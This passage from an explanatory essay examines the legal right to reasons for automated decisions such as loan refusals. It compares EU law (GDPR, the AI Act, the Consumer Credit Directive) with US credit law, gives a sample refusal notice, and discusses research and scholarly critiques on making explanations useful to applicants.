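It is also unclear when people can start to use Article 86. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose main duties the 2026 amendment postponed. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter. A job applicant who relies on Article 86 now can expect the employer to reply that it has no effect before 2 December 2027.

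### Notices of refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies to every refusal, whether by a model or a person. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

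In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons for denying credit. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give those reasons.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can give a reason as short as "length of employment", because it need not describe how or why that factor counted against the applicant. By contrast, the ruling in CK's case requires an explanation of the procedure used to reach the decision.

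The commentary also lets lenders choose the comparison that determines which reasons they list. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has missed payments and has a short job history. If most people who only just passed have also missed payments but have long job histories, she falls short of them only on job history, so her notice would list "length of employment". If the bank instead compares her with all applicants, most of whom have never missed a payment, she also falls short on her payment record, and her notice could list that too. The lender's choice has the same effect as the choice of reference applicant in a Shapley calculation, and the lender need not disclose it in the notice.

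A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. She could then find her namesake's missed payments even if the lender had given her only "length of employment" as the reason.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Applies from |
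|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit, if automated processing plays a part in the assessment | An explanation, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
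| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most high-risk systems in Annex III, unless other EU law gives the right | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Arguably August 2026, more securely December 2027 |
| US credit laws | All credit refusals | The principal reasons, and access to any credit report used | Since the 1970s |

### A notice that would probably pass

Suppose the refused applicant lives in the EU and asks the bank for an explanation. The bank could reply as follows (the details of her record are invented):

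> We refused your loan application. A computer model gave it a score of 40, and we lend to applicants who score at least 50. A loan officer reviewed the score and agreed with it. The model used two facts about you. The credit bureau's records show missed payments in your name, and your application form shows that you have been in your job for eight months. Each lowers the score, and having both lowers it further. You would have scored 70 with no missed payments on record, or 60 with at least two years in your job, and we would have approved the loan in either case. The score is a prediction and may be wrong about you. You can ask us for a copy of your data, correct it, give us your side, and have another member of staff review the decision.

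This notice identifies the data and its sources, describes the procedure in plain language, and shows how different data would have changed the result. It also covers the risk of error and the right to a review, which the Consumer Credit Directive adds. No court has approved this wording, but it closely follows the ruling in CK's case.

The notice should list both her job history and the missed payments, even though she can't change the missed payments. If the bank listed only what she can change, it would mention just her job history. That omission would matter little if her record were correct, but if the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name, the notice would not reveal the mistake, and she would wait more than a year for a loan she should have had at once.

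### What the applicant still can't tell

The notice describes the model, so it does not show whether the refusal was right. The bank could add how often applicants with scores near 40 repay, if it has ever lent to any.

A woman refused by a bank's model also can't tell from her letter whether the bank treats people like her fairly. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender. If women more often have short job histories because they took time off to raise children, the model may refuse them more often even though sex isn't an input. Detecting this pattern requires many applicants' results. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues in a policy letter that consumers and supervisors need different information, and that a single disclosure for everyone can overload consumers without giving supervisors a reliable picture of the model.

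She also can't check most of the notice. She can confirm how long she has been in her job and ask for a copy of her credit record, but she can't confirm that the model used only two facts, or that she would have scored 70 with a clean record, unless she gets the record corrected and applies again. CK was in a similar position, and learned that something was wrong only because the score she received contradicted the refusal.

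The notice also doesn't explain what the loan officer's review involved, since "reviewed the score and agreed with it" could describe half an hour with the file or three seconds.

### Whether developers can write for the public

The sample notice is easy to write for a model with two inputs. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers have to explain a more realistic system. In the study, 194 graduate students designed explanations for a hypothetical device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The device gives a severity grade from 0 to 4 based on a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Of the students on the course, 63% had experience as data scientists, and the course had included lectures and a lab session on explanation methods.

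Each student spent about eight hours writing web pages that explained the device in general and one patient's result. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 124 students one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either short or detailed, and it said that explanations were meant to preserve people's dignity, said that they were meant to help people work with AI, or gave no purpose. Grades did not depend on following the policy. In the second experiment, another 70 students received a detailed policy, were told that they were writing for nurses and patients, and were graded on compliance.

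The wording of the policy made almost no difference. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of a patient's result highlighted parts of the picture, usually with one of the tools from the course, and many lacked instructions for reading the highlights. Across both experiments, the researchers judged 88% of solutions incomprehensible to readers without knowledge of machine learning. One student printed the numerical SHAP values for the top row of pixels. About two-thirds of solutions did not connect the explanation to how people would use the device, and only a few covered what the result meant for patients or what they should do next.

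Grading improved compliance with most of the policy's requirements, but it did not make the explanations much easier to understand. Even when their work was graded, only 20% of students reported which personal data the device had used, a basic part of what the Court of Justice requires. The policy required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but only four explanations of individual results met this standard.

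The explanations the researchers thought suitable for patients contained little about the model. One consisted of a statement that the scan showed a serious condition, a description of what was happening in the eye, and advice to see a specialist urgently. The clinicians they consulted preferred a shorter explanation with only the result, the personal data used, the next step, and someone to contact with questions. That may be enough for a patient, because a specialist will examine the eye, but a person refused a loan also needs the reasons because she may have to argue against them.

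No patients or nurses read the explanations in this study, so its findings rest on the researchers' judgement, though the researchers had interviewed both groups beforehand. The students also lacked the designers and medical colleagues that a company could provide. The gain from grading comes from comparing two semesters, and the second group also knew who its readers were. However, one requirement left out of the second experiment showed no increase, which suggests that grading did cause the others to rise.

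Sovrano and colleagues matched explanation tools to legal articles and ranked SHAP first for Article 86, but they assessed only the algorithms and left out how an organisation presents the output to people. That omission matters because nearly all the developers in the experiment could run such a tool, but few could turn its output into something a patient would understand. A bank would do better to have lawyers, designers and credit staff write one template, test it on borrowers, and let the software fill in the facts and scores.

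### The "regulatory fiction" argument

Górski argues that explanations can comply with the law without helping anyone, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Developers created the explanation methods to debug their models, and in his view consumers can do nothing useful with weights, formulas or a bare statement that the lender used AI.

Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions instead of explaining their models. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, which separates how someone arrived at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. A judge must state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to her ruling, but she doesn't have to describe what went on in her mind as she reached it. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

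A justification for the refused applicant would state that the bank does not lend to people who have missed payments and have also been in their job for less than two years, give the bank's reasons for this policy, and cite the records that place her in that group. She could then dispute the records, the policy or the way the bank applied it. The sample notice describes what the model did but gives no reasons that would justify it.

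The weakness of this proposal is that a justification may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A lender could let an opaque model refuse someone and then have a lawyer or a language model find acceptable reasons for the refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against errors, and is still developing such a system. Without strict safeguards, it could produce convincing justifications that misstate the cause of a decision. Such justifications might also break the law, since the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

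A justification is safer to rely on if the bank is held to it. Suppose the bank cites missed payments as its reason for refusing a loan, and the applicant proves that they were someone else's. The bank should then have to approve the loan or openly state a new reason. It would gain little by inventing reasons, because an applicant who disproved one would be entitled to a new decision.

Górski's conclusion goes further than his evidence supports. Most of the studies he cites of people struggling with LIME and SHAP involved lawyers reading highlighted text, not borrowers reading refusal letters. The cases he discusses also predate the CK ruling, which forbids some of the practices he criticises. Where the right to an explanation applies, a bank now breaks the GDPR if it gives an applicant only its formula or tells her only that it used AI.

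Other legal scholars doubt that such rights can work at all. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that they are reassuring but misleading, because legal explanations depend on understandable causes and justified norms, which most machine learning systems can't provide. A bank can partly answer this objection by justifying its own choice of inputs and threshold. Explaining the causes of a decision is harder unless the bank uses an interpretable model such as the points table.

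*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law and concluded that current explainable AI methods do not fully meet them, especially on correctness. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

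### Correcting data and bringing claims

The best reply to these critics is that a reason can be useful without being complete. The sample notice can't show the applicant whether the model is fair, but the words "missed payments in your name" are enough for her to realise, without any knowledge of machine learning, that the bureau has confused her with somebody else.

Errors in credit reports are common enough to matter. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21% had a report changed after they disputed it. The score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Not all the participants had been refused credit, and refused applicants may well have more errors in their files.

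The study shows what people can achieve with help, but not how many would act on a letter alone. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, by Metikoš and Ausloos, examines disputes over the GDPR right before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. These disputes show what people argue about, but they leave out people who never asked for an explanation or gave up after a poor one. CK's experience suggests that many would give up, since she had to fight two court cases and wait years over a €10 contract.

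How the law delivers reasons may therefore matter as much as their content. American lenders must either give refused applicants the reasons or tell them they can ask for them, and must identify the credit bureau if they relied on its report. In Europe, many people will have to know that they have a right to an explanation and request it themselves. Lenders could remove this obstacle by including a full notice of the reasons with every refusal, as Canadian departments must when they deny someone a benefit in a decision rated at the higher impact levels.

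The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm of giving people no usable reasons for a decision. Górski describes how opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and how officials accepted the results because the computer had produced them. A notice listing the facts against each family would have given the families and their lawyers something specific to dispute, though it would not have removed the bias.

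A lender or benefits office could also test whether its notices work by recording how many people ask for a correction or review after a refusal, how many of those requests succeed, and whether these numbers change when it rewrites the notice. It could compare two versions by sending them to randomly chosen groups. A low number of requests might mean either that the refusals were sound or that people didn't understand the notice, so the office would also need to check a sample of refusals where nobody asked for a correction or review.
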